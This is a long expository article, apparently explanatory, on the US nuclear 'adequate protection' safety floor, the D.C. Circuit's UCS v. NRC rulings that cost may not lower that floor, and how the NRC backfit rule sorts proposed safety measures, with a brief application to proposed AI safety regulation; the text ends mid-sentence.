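# Adequate Protection and Cost: The Nuclear Safety Floor and Its Use for AI Regulation

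## What is the difference between a safety floor and a cost-justified improvement?

Adequate protection is the level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act, the main US statute on civilian nuclear power, requires of every licensed nuclear plant. It is a cost-blind floor, which means that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that applies the Act, must set and enforce it without regard to the cost of compliance. The NRC may also order safety measures that go beyond this floor, and it may consider cost when deciding whether to do so. These measures are called cost-justified enhancements because the NRC orders them only when their benefit justifies their cost. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this division in the Act in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), when it struck down an NRC rule on changes to existing plants.

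### The regulator and the licence

Congress created the NRC in 1974, in the same law that abolished its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC issues licences, inspects licensed sites, writes and enforces regulations, and plans for incidents. It is best known for regulating power reactors, but fuel factories, waste sites and many users of radioactive material also need its permission, according to the NRC's *Licensing* page.

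Nobody may build or run a nuclear power plant in the United States without the agency's approval, and an NRC fact sheet adds that its oversight lasts for the life of the plant. Under the older procedure approval comes in two steps. A company obtains a construction permit, builds, and then asks for an operating licence. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), read the Act to require a positive finding at the second step: before the reactor runs, the Commission must find that its operation will provide adequate protection. A company can therefore finish a plant at great expense and never obtain leave to switch it on. (A newer route offers one combined licence for construction and operation.)

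An operating licence lets the owner run the reactor up to a stated power level and hold the nuclear material it needs. According to GAIN's *Frequently Asked Regulatory Questions*, published by a nuclear innovation programme at Idaho National Laboratory, the owner must go on satisfying the restrictions and commitments that the NRC reviewed when it approved the application. Later changes in the law also apply, because every licence is subject to the provisions of the Act "now or hereafter in effect" and to all valid rules of the Commission. Most disputes about cost begin with these later changes. A pump or a wall that would have been cheap to include in the original design can be very expensive to add to a plant that has been running for twenty years, and the NRC may still require it. The regulations use the term "backfit" for a change that a new or reinterpreted requirement imposes on an already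 approved plant.

### A duty and a power

Section 182(a) of the Act contains the duty. It appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *License applications*, and most of it concerns what an applicant must put in writing, such as technical and financial qualifications, the source of the nuclear material, and the characteristics of the facility. The applicant must also supply whatever information the Commission needs to find that the use of nuclear material "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The statutory sentence does not define "adequate" or mention cost. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless treated it as a command that binds the NRC both when it considers an application and for as long as the plant runs.

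Section 161 lists the NRC's powers. It authorises the NRC to issue the standards it considers "necessary or desirable" in order "to protect health or to minimize danger to life or property", and a further subsection extends this to the design, location and operation of facilities. The NRC can choose whether to use these powers, whereas section 182(a) requires it to ensure adequate protection. Minimising danger is also a more ambitious aim than adequate protection, because a plant can be safe enough to license and still carry a risk that another device would reduce.

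### What "adequate" means

Adequate protection accepts some risk. The NRC uses the phrase "no undue risk" for the same standard, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that the required level "almost certainly will not" be zero risk. The court gave the examples of driving a car and breathing city air, which it took from an earlier Supreme Court decision on workplace safety. Both can harm people, but few would call either unsafe. A plant can therefore meet the standard and still have an accident.

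Section 182(a) gives no number and no list of equipment, so the NRC has to decide what adequate protection requires. For decades it did so mainly through the "design basis", the set of faults, accidents and natural hazards that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. An NRC task force set up after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant observed that the agency had frequently equated protection against these events with adequate protection, and had treated anything beyond them as an enhancement whose cost had to be justified.

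What counts as adequate protection also changes over time. Regulators once licensed reactors that had no emergency core cooling system, which the task force said could not happen under current rules. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC required plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion. It classed these preparations as part of adequate protection, although they went well beyond the traditional design basis. The task force called adequate protection an "evolving safety standard". The word "floor" is therefore slightly misleading, because new knowledge can move the minimum even though cost may not lower it.

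The adequate protection standard has so far survived changes in federal nuclear policy. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement while remaining consistent with its duty to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", according to an NRC report to Congress. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* prints both versions. The old one contained that phrase, while the new one refers instead to "enabling the safe and secure use" of nuclear technology. However, a mission statement does not amend section 182(a). When the NRC proposed in July 2026 to drop a separate requirement to keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable", it said that adequate protection would stay, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation ‘as low as is reasonably achievable’*.

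### Two measures at one plant

A reactor needs electricity even after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat and the equipment that removes the heat needs power. *Dark and Dangerous* (Lochbaum 2015), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group that brought the 1987 case, describes two rules that address this need. An early rule required each plant to connect its safety systems to both the outside grid and its own power supply, usually diesel generators that start when the grid fails. A much later rule covered station blackout, in which the grid and the generators fail together. Lochbaum compares the grid and the generators to a belt and suspenders, and says the industry saw the further precaution as excessive.

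The emergency generators belong to the first tier. They are part of the equipment a plant uses to handle design-basis accidents, which a slide in the NRC's *Staff Recommendations to Disposition Fukushima Near-Term Task Force Recommendation 1* (2014) lists under adequate protection. The same slide puts station blackout in the second tier, "cost-justified substantial safety increase". The blackout rule, issued in 1988, requires a plant to keep its core cool for a set time without alternating current from either the grid or its emergency generators. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003) found that every plant had trained its staff and could cope with a blackout for four or eight hours. Some had bought additional generators.

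Both measures guard against the same disaster, a melted core. The NRC put them in different tiers based on its judgment of how much danger remained once a plant had grid power and its own generators, and people can disagree with that judgment. An incident at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in March 1990 showed that the danger was real. A reactor shut down for refuelling lost its connection to the grid while one of its two diesel generators was disassembled. The other started but cut out after 70 seconds because of a faulty sensor. By the time workers restored cooling, the water in the reactor vessel had warmed from 90°F to about 136°F.

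Lochbaum argues that if the upgrades required by the blackout rule were needed for safety, it was irresponsible to let dozens of reactors run for decades without them. The NRC could reply that it already considered the plants adequately protected, so the Act left it free to study blackouts, which it had formally listed as an unresolved safety issue in 1980, and to act when it thought the improvement was worthwhile. That reply holds only if the NRC was right that the plants were adequately protected. If the NRC had decided that adequate protection required plants to survive a blackout, neither the expense nor the industry's objections to it could have justified leaving them without that ability.

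### Four points at which cost can enter

Cost can enter a safety decision at four points, so "May the regulator consider cost?" is too broad a question. The generators and the blackout rule can illustrate all four.

One decision is where to set the minimum. The NRC has to decide whether adequate protection requires on-site generators and, if so, how reliable they must be. It is not allowed to set a lower requirement because generators are expensive.

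Enforcing a standard against a particular firm is a separate matter from setting the minimum. The D.C. Circuit held that the NRC must apply the standard "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty" from a company that says it cannot afford to comply. A legal system could still weigh cost when it writes the standard and then allow no exceptions. The NRC took roughly that position on new safety standards in its brief to the court, and lost.

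Cost may also influence the choice among methods that all meet the minimum. If two makes of generator would both do the job, the law does not require the company to buy the more expensive one. Under the backfit rule (*Backfitting* in the Code of Federal Regulations), the company ordinarily makes this choice. If the NRC has to prescribe one method, it may consider cost, provided the method achieves adequate protection. Considering cost in this way is harmless as long as every option meets the standard. If the cheaper generator fails to start so often that it falls short, choosing it to save money lowers the minimum.

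The NRC may openly weigh cost when deciding whether to go beyond the minimum, as it did with station blackout. The D.C. Circuit said that it may even use a strict cost-benefit analysis, which compares the money value of the expected benefits with the costs. Since the NRC doesn't have to use its section 161 power at all, it can hardly be wrong to consider whether using it makes economic sense.

### A firm's hardship and society's cost

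The word "cost" is also ambiguous. It can mean commercial hardship, as when a company argues that compliance would be too expensive, would waste money it has already spent or would put it behind its competitors. It can also mean the cost to society, which is what everyone gives up for the sake of the measure, whoever pays. The two can differ greatly. A precaution may bankrupt a weak company even though it is well worth its cost to the public, while a rich company may easily afford one that does almost no good.

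Under US nuclear law, a firm's lack of money is a reason to refuse it a licence, not a reason to relax the licence's terms, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires an applicant to be "technically and financially qualified". The rule has an exception for electric utilities that apply for an operating licence. A notice in the Federal Register (2004) traces the exception to cost-of-service ratemaking, in which public authorities set a utility's prices so that it can recover its costs. Under that system, a cost to the utility becomes a cost to its customers. In a 1985 report quoted by the D.C. Circuit, the head of the NRC's own regulatory reform task force complained that past backfits had "cost consumers billions of dollars".

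The distinction between hardship to the owner and cost to society matters because the case for ignoring hardship is much stronger. A plant's neighbours are in no less danger because its owner is short of money. Cost to society is harder to dismiss because it may include deaths. Judge Williams, who wrote separately in the 1987 case, imagined a very expensive precaution that would save a modest number of lives at a time when other sources of energy were scarce. If insisting on it kept nuclear plants out of use, the energy shortage and economic disruption might kill more people than the precaution would save. Williams thought such a situation unlikely, but declined to join the majority's statement that cost is always irrelevant to adequate protection. That statement covers "economic costs" in general and makes no exception for costs that fall on the public.

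The same questions arise in AI regulation, where some writers want developers to prove that their systems are safe before building or releasing them. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) takes nuclear regulation as one of its models and proposes that developers of high-risk AI show that certain risks are below thresholds set by a regulator. The burden of proof would rest on the company, as it does on an applicant for a reactor licence. A legislature that adopted such a duty would have to decide whether expense is an excuse, including whether the regulator may choose a looser threshold because a strict one would keep useful products off the market, and whether a developer that cannot afford to produce the evidence may release its system anyway.

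## Why did a court hold that cost may not lower adequate protection?

The NRC's first attempt to settle when an already licensed plant must add new safety equipment drew criticism both from people who thought the agency demanded too little of old plants and from people who thought it demanded too much. The NRC responded in 1985 with a new rule that included a cost test. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) sued to have the test removed, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in 1987.

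### The 1970 rule and its critics

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued the first backfit rule in 1970, because fast-changing reactor technology kept producing safety features that older plants lacked. The rule let the agency order a backfit that would provide "substantial, additional protection which is required for the public health and safety". A plant that did not comply with its licence or existing regulations had to correct the fault in any case. The rule gave no test for "substantial" and did not mention cost.

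The NRC's general counsel, Bickwit (1979), pointed out a difficulty with this wording in a memorandum to the commissioners, *Adequate Protection of the Health and Safety of the Public*. He asked how the NRC could find a new feature "required for the public health and safety" and then exempt older plants from it, as it often did under a practice known as grandfathering. Bickwit could not see how the NRC could justify treating older plants differently without considering things other than safety, such as cost and the need for electricity.

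GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, found that in practice NRC staff had not applied the rule's test, because they had not analysed whether each backfit would substantially improve safety. Instead they suggested changes through questions they raised while reviewing a company's application for an operating licence. The company did not formally have to make these changes, but arguing could delay the plant's opening, and installing the equipment was usually cheaper. Two companies spent about $100,000 per plant on instruments to measure a chemical that helps control the nuclear reaction. The NRC later decided that accidents involving the chemical posed no significant risk to the public. Another requirement, on testing emergency diesel generators, made the generators less reliable.

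The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 drew wider attention to the rule. The President's commission on the accident complained that the rule had not forced the NRC to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. Other critics, including the NRC's reform task force, complained that the agency ordered changes without regard to need or expense. GAO reported an industry estimate that backfits had cost as much as $90 million at each of the 35 oldest plants. Both complaints could be true, because an agency with no settled procedure can impose a trivial change on one plant and overlook a serious weakness at another.

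### The cost test and footnote 3

In September 1983 the NRC invited comments on two draft rules, one by its task force and the other by the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association. The final rule took effect on 21 October 1985. It kept the requirement of a substantial increase in protection and added that this increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. NRC staff had to prepare a written analysis covering nine factors, including the change in risk to the public, the radiation exposure of workers, the cost of installation and downtime, and the effect of making the plant more complicated.

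The rule did not apply the cost test when a plant had to be brought back into line with its licence, the regulations or its owner's written commitments, or when the NRC had to act at once to prevent an undue risk. In the second case, the staff had to document their reasons afterwards. Footnote 3 required an analysis for changes that were necessary to prevent an undue risk but could wait. Cost could be considered in that analysis only when choosing among acceptable solutions.

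The NRC would ignore cost when it made companies meet the standard of adequate protection, or "no undue risk". But if it considered tightening the standard, it would ask whether the benefits to public health and safety justified the costs to licensees. Read alone, the footnote seems to exempt from the cost test any change that a plant needed to provide adequate protection. However, in the explanation it published with the rule, the NRC said that the exceptions did not cover "new or modified interpretations of what constitutes no undue risk", and it confirmed this in its brief to the court.

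Suppose, for example, that the NRC requires a coastal plant to withstand a five-metre flood, and the owner's wall is only four metres high. The NRC would order the missing metre whatever it cost. Now suppose the NRC concludes from new research that the plant is unsafe unless it can withstand a seven-metre flood. Requiring the extra two metres would depend on a new interpretation of "no undue risk", so the NRC would order them only if they passed the cost test. If they failed, the plant would only have to meet the five-metre standard, which the NRC no longer believed was safe enough.

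The D.C. Circuit held that this approach put cost into "the very core of the adequate-protection standard". The judges conceded that the rule could conceivably be read as lawful, but they would not rely on that reading because of the NRC's own statements. They called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the NRC had made it vague on purpose. They struck down the whole rule, along with the manual chapter that told staff how to apply it.

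### Silence in the statute

Section 182(a) does not mention cost. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that Congress had known how to ask for a comparison of costs and benefits since at least the Flood Control Act of 1936, and would presumably have said so if it had wanted to require or allow one here. The court did not treat this argument as conclusive. It acknowledged that "adequate" gives the agency some discretion, and that a reasonable person might think this discretion extended to matters other than safety.

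The Atomic Energy Act's silence on cost is weak evidence of what Congress intended, because Congress had also excluded cost in another law, the 1958 Delaney Clause, which bans food additives that cause cancer. Bickwit placed the Act between that clause and the pesticide and chemical laws that require regulators to consider economic effects.

Bickwit's memorandum also raises a more basic objection, taken from the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own laws on toxic pollutants. Once a law accepts some risk, the regulator needs a reason for accepting that much and no more, and the size of the risk alone is not a sufficient reason. Bickwit concluded that the NRC could consider the cost to electricity customers and the need for power, as long as safety remained its "paramount consideration".

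The objection proves that the regulator needs some yardstick, but it does not have to be cost. In a 1973 report that Bickwit describes, NRC staff compared nuclear risk with everyday risks, as the D.C. Circuit did with its example of driving. The staff proposed that the risk from reactors should be very small compared with most other risks of life, and took this to mean no more than one serious accident in 1,000 years across all US plants. With 1,000 plants in operation, each could have at most one chance in a million of such an accident per year. The staff did not explain how they chose the goal, and it never became a regulation, but it shows that an agency can state a minimum without using cost.

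### What Congress and its witnesses said

The court also looked at the Act's history. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on producing nuclear fuel because it considered private production too dangerous. In 1954 it let private companies into the industry under close regulation. The D.C. Circuit found nothing in the Act that allowed the agency to consider economic costs, and nothing in the legislative history suggesting that it should.

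Bickwit records that in 1954 two members of the House, Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, complained that the proposed licensing standards ignored the public's interest in cheap electricity. Congress passed the bill with those standards intact, so it had heard an economic argument about licensing and left it out of the law. This history would have supported the court's reasoning, although the complaint concerned the price of power rather than the price of safety equipment.

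The court relied instead on hearings held twenty years later, when Congress was preparing to create the NRC. An industry witness asked for a process that would show whether added safety was worth the added delay and expense. Holifield replied that this would undoubtedly require amending the Atomic Energy Act. Senator Ribicoff then asked the AEC's director of regulation, Manning Muntzing, whether the agency ever let cost prevent the use of the newest safety devices. Muntzing answered that safety came first and that "If it costs additional money, it costs additional money." The court concluded that Congress, the agency and the industry all understood cost to be irrelevant to the basic safety standard.

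The hearings do not support such a firm conclusion. According to Bickwit, AEC Commissioner William Anders, who later chaired the NRC, immediately qualified Muntzing's answer. Anders said it would be "irresponsible not to balance" an incremental gain in safety against its incremental cost. The court quoted Muntzing but not Anders, although it cited Bickwit's memorandum on other points. Ribicoff had also asked about the newest devices, which may go well beyond the minimum. If Muntzing's answer stated the law, the NRC could not consider cost even above the floor, yet the court went on to hold that it could.

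### Money already spent

The court's main precedent was the Supreme Court's 1961 decision in *Power Reactor*. The AEC had let a company start building an experimental reactor near Detroit before it had resolved several serious safety questions, including whether the plant had to withstand a melted core. Three unions sued, fearing that the AEC would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had invested a large sum. The Supreme Court wrote that the AEC was "absolutely denied any authority to consider this investment", and that the company was building at its own risk.

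*Power Reactor* is good authority for rejecting the argument that refusing a license would waste money already spent. It is weaker authority for excluding the cost of future safety measures. The Court's statement about authority repeated what the company and the government had conceded, so the justices did not have to resolve a dispute about it. A sound cost-benefit analysis also ignores money already spent, because no decision can recover it. A regulator could therefore follow *Power Reactor* fully and still ask whether a new pump was worth its price.

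Bickwit recommended a narrow reading for similar reasons, but warned that the opinion's tone counted against giving cost the same weight as safety. The D.C. Circuit quoted part of this advice and accepted that the opinion's holding was "narrower and more fact-specific" than its own. The court used the case to support a conclusion it had already drawn from the text and history.

### Need for the plant

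The court found more direct help in the agency's own past decisions. In *Maine Yankee* (1973), a plant's opponents asked an AEC appeal board to weigh the plant's risks against its benefits. They argued that some risk remained even when a plant met every regulation, and that the AEC could accept this risk only if the plant's benefits outweighed it. They also thought there was too little evidence of benefit.

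The board refused, writing that "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed". The D.C. Circuit adopted this interpretation. The board was plainly right that demand for electricity does not change the chance of an accident. However, that does not settle how great a chance is acceptable, and people who want to consider benefits would weigh them in deciding that. *Maine Yankee* also concerned the value of a plant, not the price of a safety measure, although Bickwit thought it reasonable to infer that cost would be irrelevant too.

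The 1987 opinion does not mention that the same court had already reviewed *Maine Yankee*. Christensen (1975), in *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, upheld the licence but separated safety from benefit less clearly. The AEC had in fact weighed the plant's risks and benefits under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. It had found that the region's need for power outweighed the small remaining risk from radiation. Christensen relied on that finding and wrote that this statute and the Atomic Energy Act had to be read together. The two decisions are compatible if the environmental review is an additional requirement, which lets the agency reject a plant that is safe enough but not approve one that is unsafe. Even so, the 1975 judgment gives little support to the idea that safety and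 benefit should be considered separately.

Two other cases in Bickwit's memorandum seem to conflict on whether the difficulty of meeting a safety requirement can count against it. In *Siegel v. AEC* (1968), the D.C. Circuit let the AEC license plants that could not withstand an attack by a foreign enemy, partly because requiring them to do so would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy. That looks like a judgment about what the industry could bear. In the *Malibu* case of 1967, the AEC required a plant near an active earthquake fault in California to be able to survive movement of the ground beneath it. Engineers did not know how to build such a plant, so the applicant could not meet the requirement at any price, and the decision amounted to a refusal.

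### Why cost may count above the floor

UCS wanted the court to rule more broadly that the Act never allows the NRC to consider cost in deciding on a backfit. The NRC replied that section 161 let it go beyond adequate protection and consider cost when it did so. UCS objected that the NRC could cite no case or legislative history that mentioned this second standard. The idea was indeed new. When Bickwit suggested in 1979 that the words "minimize danger" in section 161 could support a second tier, he described them as "completely unexplored" for that purpose.

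The D.C. Circuit nevertheless rejected UCS's argument. Section 182(a) already requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection, so section 161's power to protect health and minimise danger would add nothing if it went no further. The court therefore read section 161 as authorising protection beyond the adequate level. Because that power is optional, the NRC may consider cost in using it.

Judge Williams agreed with this part of the judgment and gave a practical reason for it. A safety device may be cheap to include in a new plant but expensive to add to an old one. With invented figures, the device might provide $10 million worth of safety at any plant, but cost $1 million in a new plant and $50 million in an operating one. If cost could never count, the NRC would have to treat both plants alike. It could order the device everywhere, which would waste money and might force old plants to close,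 or nowhere, which would deny the workers and neighbours of new plants a benefit worth ten times its cost.

With two tiers, the NRC can require the device in new plants only. This also answers Bickwit's question about grandfathering, as long as the old plants are adequately protected without the device. Williams added that owners might not buy worthwhile devices voluntarily, because bankruptcy law and statutory limits on liability could spare them much of the cost of an accident.

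### Did the court need to decide the point?

Williams did not join the majority's ruling on the first tier. He called it dictum, a statement about the law that a court does not need for its decision and that later courts may disregard. UCS and the NRC agreed that cost had no place under section 182(a), and the NRC defended its cost test only under section 161. Since nobody had argued for considering cost in the first tier, Williams thought the majority was "borrowing trouble" by forbidding it, especially as he could imagine circumstances in which the prohibition would cause deaths. He would have sent the rule back to the NRC because the agency's explanations were inconsistent.

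Williams was right that a narrower ground was available, but the majority's ground depends on the disputed point. The NRC stated in its brief that it would weigh cost before adopting a stricter standard of "no undue risk", and the majority could not call this unlawful without deciding whether the Act allowed it. Williams suggested that the NRC might avoid the contradiction by giving "no undue risk" and "adequate protection" different meanings, but he acknowledged that the agency had generally used the two phrases to mean the same thing.

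UCS lost its broadest argument but defeated the rule. In a later order, the court treated UCS as the prevailing party and awarded it attorney fees, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1988), a law reporter's summary of that order.

### The 1988 rule and the second lawsuit

The NRC issued a new rule on 6 June 1988. It kept the cost test for most backfits but added an explicit exception for "defining or redefining" the level of protection that counts as adequate. In the flood example, the NRC would now have to decide whether seven metres was necessary without considering the cost of the wall. The rule also stated that the NRC "shall always require" a backfit that is necessary for adequate protection. The present regulation is still based on this rule.

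UCS sued again, arguing that the new rule had the same defect as the old one. It said that without objective criteria to separate necessary improvements from optional ones, the NRC could still let cost influence which improvements it treated as necessary. Mikva (1989), who had also written the 1987 opinion, replied in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that Congress had not defined adequate protection or told the NRC to define it. The 1987 judgment had required only a rule that followed the Act, and the new rule did.

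Mikva also accepted the NRC's account of how the rule would work. The NRC would usually check whether a plant complied with its licence and the existing regulations, and could presume that a plant that did so provided adequate protection. If new information overcame that presumption, the agency would use its technical judgment without considering cost. UCS had itself conceded that adequate protection was "an evolving standard", which made it harder for UCS to demand a fixed formula.

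UCS's other arguments concerned the second tier and the procedure. It complained that the rule listed many costs, even the NRC's own expenses, but left out benefits such as the savings from preventing an accident. Mikva answered that the list was not complete and that staff had to consider any other relevant information. UCS also objected to estimates of accident probability and to putting a money value on human life. The court found that the rule did not require the NRC to rely on such estimates, and that assigning such values is part of cost-benefit analysis. On public participation, it held that the staff manual was an internal guide that it had no power to review. Members of the public could still petition the NRC to order a backfit.

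UCS said the NRC had misapplied the new rule in two recent decisions. The court refused to strike down a rule because the agency might misapply it, and left UCS free to challenge particular decisions later. This was a reasonable response to a challenge to the rule's wording, but it did not address UCS's main worry. An agency that is barred from mentioning cost when it defines adequate protection can still consider it, and without objective criteria an outsider will find that hard to prove.

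### The holding after *Chevron*

The second case largely disposed of Williams's objection within the D.C. Circuit. Mikva wrote that the 1987 interpretation "now governs", and the panel, which included two judges who had not sat in the first case, applied it as binding law. Some later citations concern other matters, as when the court in *National Mining Association v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* cited Mikva's 1989 opinion on whether judges should assume that an agency will misapply its regulations.

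In 1987, the D.C. Circuit decided for itself what the Act meant, as the Supreme Court has required judges to do since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). That decision overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The D.C. Circuit said that it owed the NRC no deference on a pure question of statutory interpretation, and that the Act was clear enough to produce the same result under *Chevron*. Williams thought the first statement misread Supreme Court precedent, but *Loper Bright* has made that dispute obsolete.

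The change therefore does little to weaken the ban on considering cost. In one respect it strengthens the ban, because the NRC can no longer defend a new, cost-sensitive reading of section 182(a) merely by showing that the reading is reasonable. *Loper Bright* does recognise that Congress may leave a matter to an agency's discretion, and "adequate" is the sort of word that suggests such discretion. The 1989 judgment likewise left the technical content of adequate protection to the NRC. A company could argue that this discretion extends to cost, but D.C. Circuit precedent is against this.

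Other appeals courts and the Supreme Court need not follow that precedent. They could reexamine the statute's silence, the concession in *Power Reactor* and the testimony that the 1987 opinion left out. It is defensible to read this material as completely banning the consideration of cost, but the court overstated its case when it called the answer clear. The NRC's own general counsel had studied much of the same evidence eight years earlier and concluded that the agency could consider cost.

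## How does the backfit rule sort a proposed safety measure?

The backfit rule that the D.C. Circuit upheld in 1989 turns the two tiers into a procedure that NRC staff must follow before making the owner of an approved plant change anything. They ask whether the change is a backfit, and whether the plant needs it for adequate protection or to comply with existing requirements. A backfit that serves neither purpose must bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies its cost.

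The backfit rule is section 50.109 of Title 10, the energy title of the federal regulations. eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* gives the text as of July 2026. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990) described the procedure for staff and industry two years after the NRC adopted the rule. In March 2020, the NRC released a much longer draft, also titled *Backfitting Guidelines*, for public comment. The staff sent a revised text to the commissioners a year later, according to the NRC's *SECY-21-0037* (2021), but the agency's website still listed the revision as a draft in August 2026.

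### What counts as a backfit

A backfit must change the plant's equipment or design, or the procedures or organisation needed to build or run it. Both a taller flood wall and a new drill for the control-room crew can be backfits. The change must result from a new or amended regulation, or from a staff interpretation that differs from the previous one. It must also come after a cut-off date, which for an operating plant is the date of its operating licence.

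Allison and colleagues listed several things outside the rule. A request for information is not a backfit because it changes nothing at the plant, but the NRC must still show, under a separate rule, that the safety issue is important enough to justify the work of answering. The backfit rule also excludes voluntary measures, requirements that come directly from a statute, administrative matters such as how many copies of a report a company must submit, and most relaxations of existing requirements.

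It can be hard to tell whether the staff have changed their interpretation, because someone first has to establish the old one. The NRC's 2020 draft counts only documented interpretations and warns inspectors to word their reports carefully. If an inspection report states that a company complied with a requirement, the staff have taken a position. An inspector who later finds a violation in the same equipment may then have to treat the finding as a change of position, which brings in the backfit rule. The usual wording, that inspectors "did not identify any findings", avoids this problem because it leaves open the possibility that they missed something, since they check only a sample.

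The NRC's general guidance describes acceptable ways to meet its regulations, but it does not bind a particular plant until the plant's owner adopts it or the NRC imposes it. A company can therefore lawfully run a plant for decades under an approach that the NRC would no longer recommend to anyone else.

The rule also does not cover new conditions that the NRC attaches when it approves a company's request, such as a request to run a reactor at higher power. The agency calls this "forward fitting". Under its policy, the condition must directly relate to the request, and the staff must be unable to approve the request without it. The staff must then consider the cost, unless the condition is necessary for adequate protection.

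Section 50.109 applies to power reactors, and the NRC has similar rules for plants that make nuclear fuel and sites that store spent fuel. The NRC adopted these rules without any statute requiring them, so it could change the cost test by issuing a new regulation. It could not remove the duty to ensure adequate protection that way, because Congress imposed that duty.

Reactors that use an NRC-certified design have additional protection against later changes. The NRC treats the questions it settled in the certification as closed and may reopen them only on certain grounds, one of which is that a change would make plants of the same design more alike. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed to drop this ground to make it harder to order changes during construction. The final rule was due on 26 February 2027, according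 to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

### Adequate protection comes first

Once the staff know that a measure is a backfit, they look for an exception to the cost test. Paragraph (a)(4) of the rule lists three, with compliance before the two that concern adequate protection. In November 2016, however, the Commission directed the staff to consider adequate protection before any other justification. The NRC bases this priority on its duty under the Atomic Energy Act.

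One exception covers action necessary to ensure adequate protection at a plant. For example, inspectors might find a kind of corrosion that no regulation mentions and that could burst a cooling pipe. The plant would no longer be as safe as the NRC requires, even though the required level of safety had not changed. The other exception covers "defining or redefining" the level of adequate protection, as in the earlier example of a flood standard that rises from five metres to seven.

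In both cases the staff do not have to show that the safety gain is substantial or that it justifies the cost. Under paragraph (a)(5), the NRC also cannot decline to act, because it "shall always require" a backfit if it determines that the backfit is necessary for adequate protection. A company that wants to avoid the expense therefore has to argue that the plant is already adequately protected.

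The staff must still set out in writing the objectives of the change, the reasons for it and the basis for using the exception. The 2020 draft also requires them to cover the risk of doing nothing and to analyze separately whether the danger calls for immediate action. If it does, the NRC can issue the order first and write the explanation afterwards. The commissioners themselves must review proposed backfits that rest on adequate protection, although they may delegate other reviews.

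Once the NRC has fixed the level of protection, paragraph (a)(7) allows cost to influence how a plant reaches it. Suppose a plant could survive the seven-metre flood by building a higher wall for $40 million, moving its generators uphill for $25 million, or installing watertight doors for $8 million. The owner can ordinarily choose among them. If the NRC has a reason to prescribe one, it may choose the doors because they are cheapest.

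### Compliance with existing requirements

If a measure is not necessary for adequate protection, the staff ask whether the plant needs it to comply with its licence, the NRC's rules and orders, or its owner's written commitments. If so, they again need only a written explanation instead of a full backfit analysis.

The NRC has changed its view of cost when a plant must be brought into compliance. Allison and colleagues wrote in 1990 that economic costs could not be considered in such cases. The NRC's 2020 draft requires cost to be considered under every justification except adequate protection, which excludes it entirely. The agency based this on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a Supreme Court decision on air pollution, which it understood to mean that an agency should normally give some thought to the cost of a new requirement unless Congress has indicated otherwise. The draft is not binding,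 and the text of the backfit rule has not changed on this point.

When the Commission issued the 1985 rule, it also limited the compliance exception to cases where a company has failed to meet "known and established standards" because of an "omission or mistake of fact". A new NRC interpretation of what compliance means does not qualify. Otherwise, the staff could avoid the cost test by reading an old regulation more strictly and declaring that the plant had violated it all along.

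### What a "substantial increase" means

Under paragraph (a)(3), a measure that fits none of the exceptions must substantially increase overall protection, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs at the affected plant. A very cheap measure can justify its cost and still fail because the increase in protection is too small to count as substantial.

The rule gives no number for "substantial". In practice, the staff begin with the frequency of core damage, or how often they expect an accident to damage the reactor's fuel. They also consider the chance that the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, would then fail and release radioactive material. For requirements that apply to many plants, the NRC's guidelines use these two estimates to screen proposed measures. A measure that cuts the frequency of core damage by more than 1 in 10,000 per year at each reactor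 goes on to the cost comparison, while one that cuts it by less than 1 in a million per year ordinarily goes no further. Between these figures, the result depends partly on how likely the containment is to fail.

Calculations can miss some of a safety measure's value. An additional barrier against an accident, for example, may be valuable because engineers could be wrong about the existing ones, and a calculation that assumes the engineers are right will leave this out. *Nuclear Energy Institute Comments on September 13, 2016 Public Meeting* (Pietrangelo, 2016), a letter from the industry's trade association to an NRC committee, listed several open policy questions, including when staff may rely on factors they cannot quantify.

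Paragraph (c) lists nine factors for the analysis:

1. the objectives of the backfit
2. the work that the owner would have to do
3. the change in the risk to the public from an accidental release
4. the effect on workers' exposure to radiation
5. the cost of installation and upkeep, including lost operating time or construction delay
6. the effect on safety of making the plant or its operation more complex
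7. the burden on the NRC's own resources
8. differences in the type, design or age of plants
9. whether the backfit is temporary or final

The NRC considers these factors "as may be appropriate", along with any other relevant information and the plant's other scheduled work. The list does not assign weights, so two analysts could follow it faithfully and disagree. Only the third factor directly measures public safety, but the fourth and sixth can count against a proposal on safety grounds. Installing a new pump may expose workers to radiation, and additional valves and controls give operators more chances to make mistakes.

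The rule also bars the NRC from delaying a licensing decision while it prepares the analysis. In 1985, Congress's auditors described pressure to accept doubtful changes, and this ban removes some of that pressure.

### The value of averted harm

To compare safety with cost, the staff express both in dollars. The basic calculation for a measure that makes an accident less likely is:

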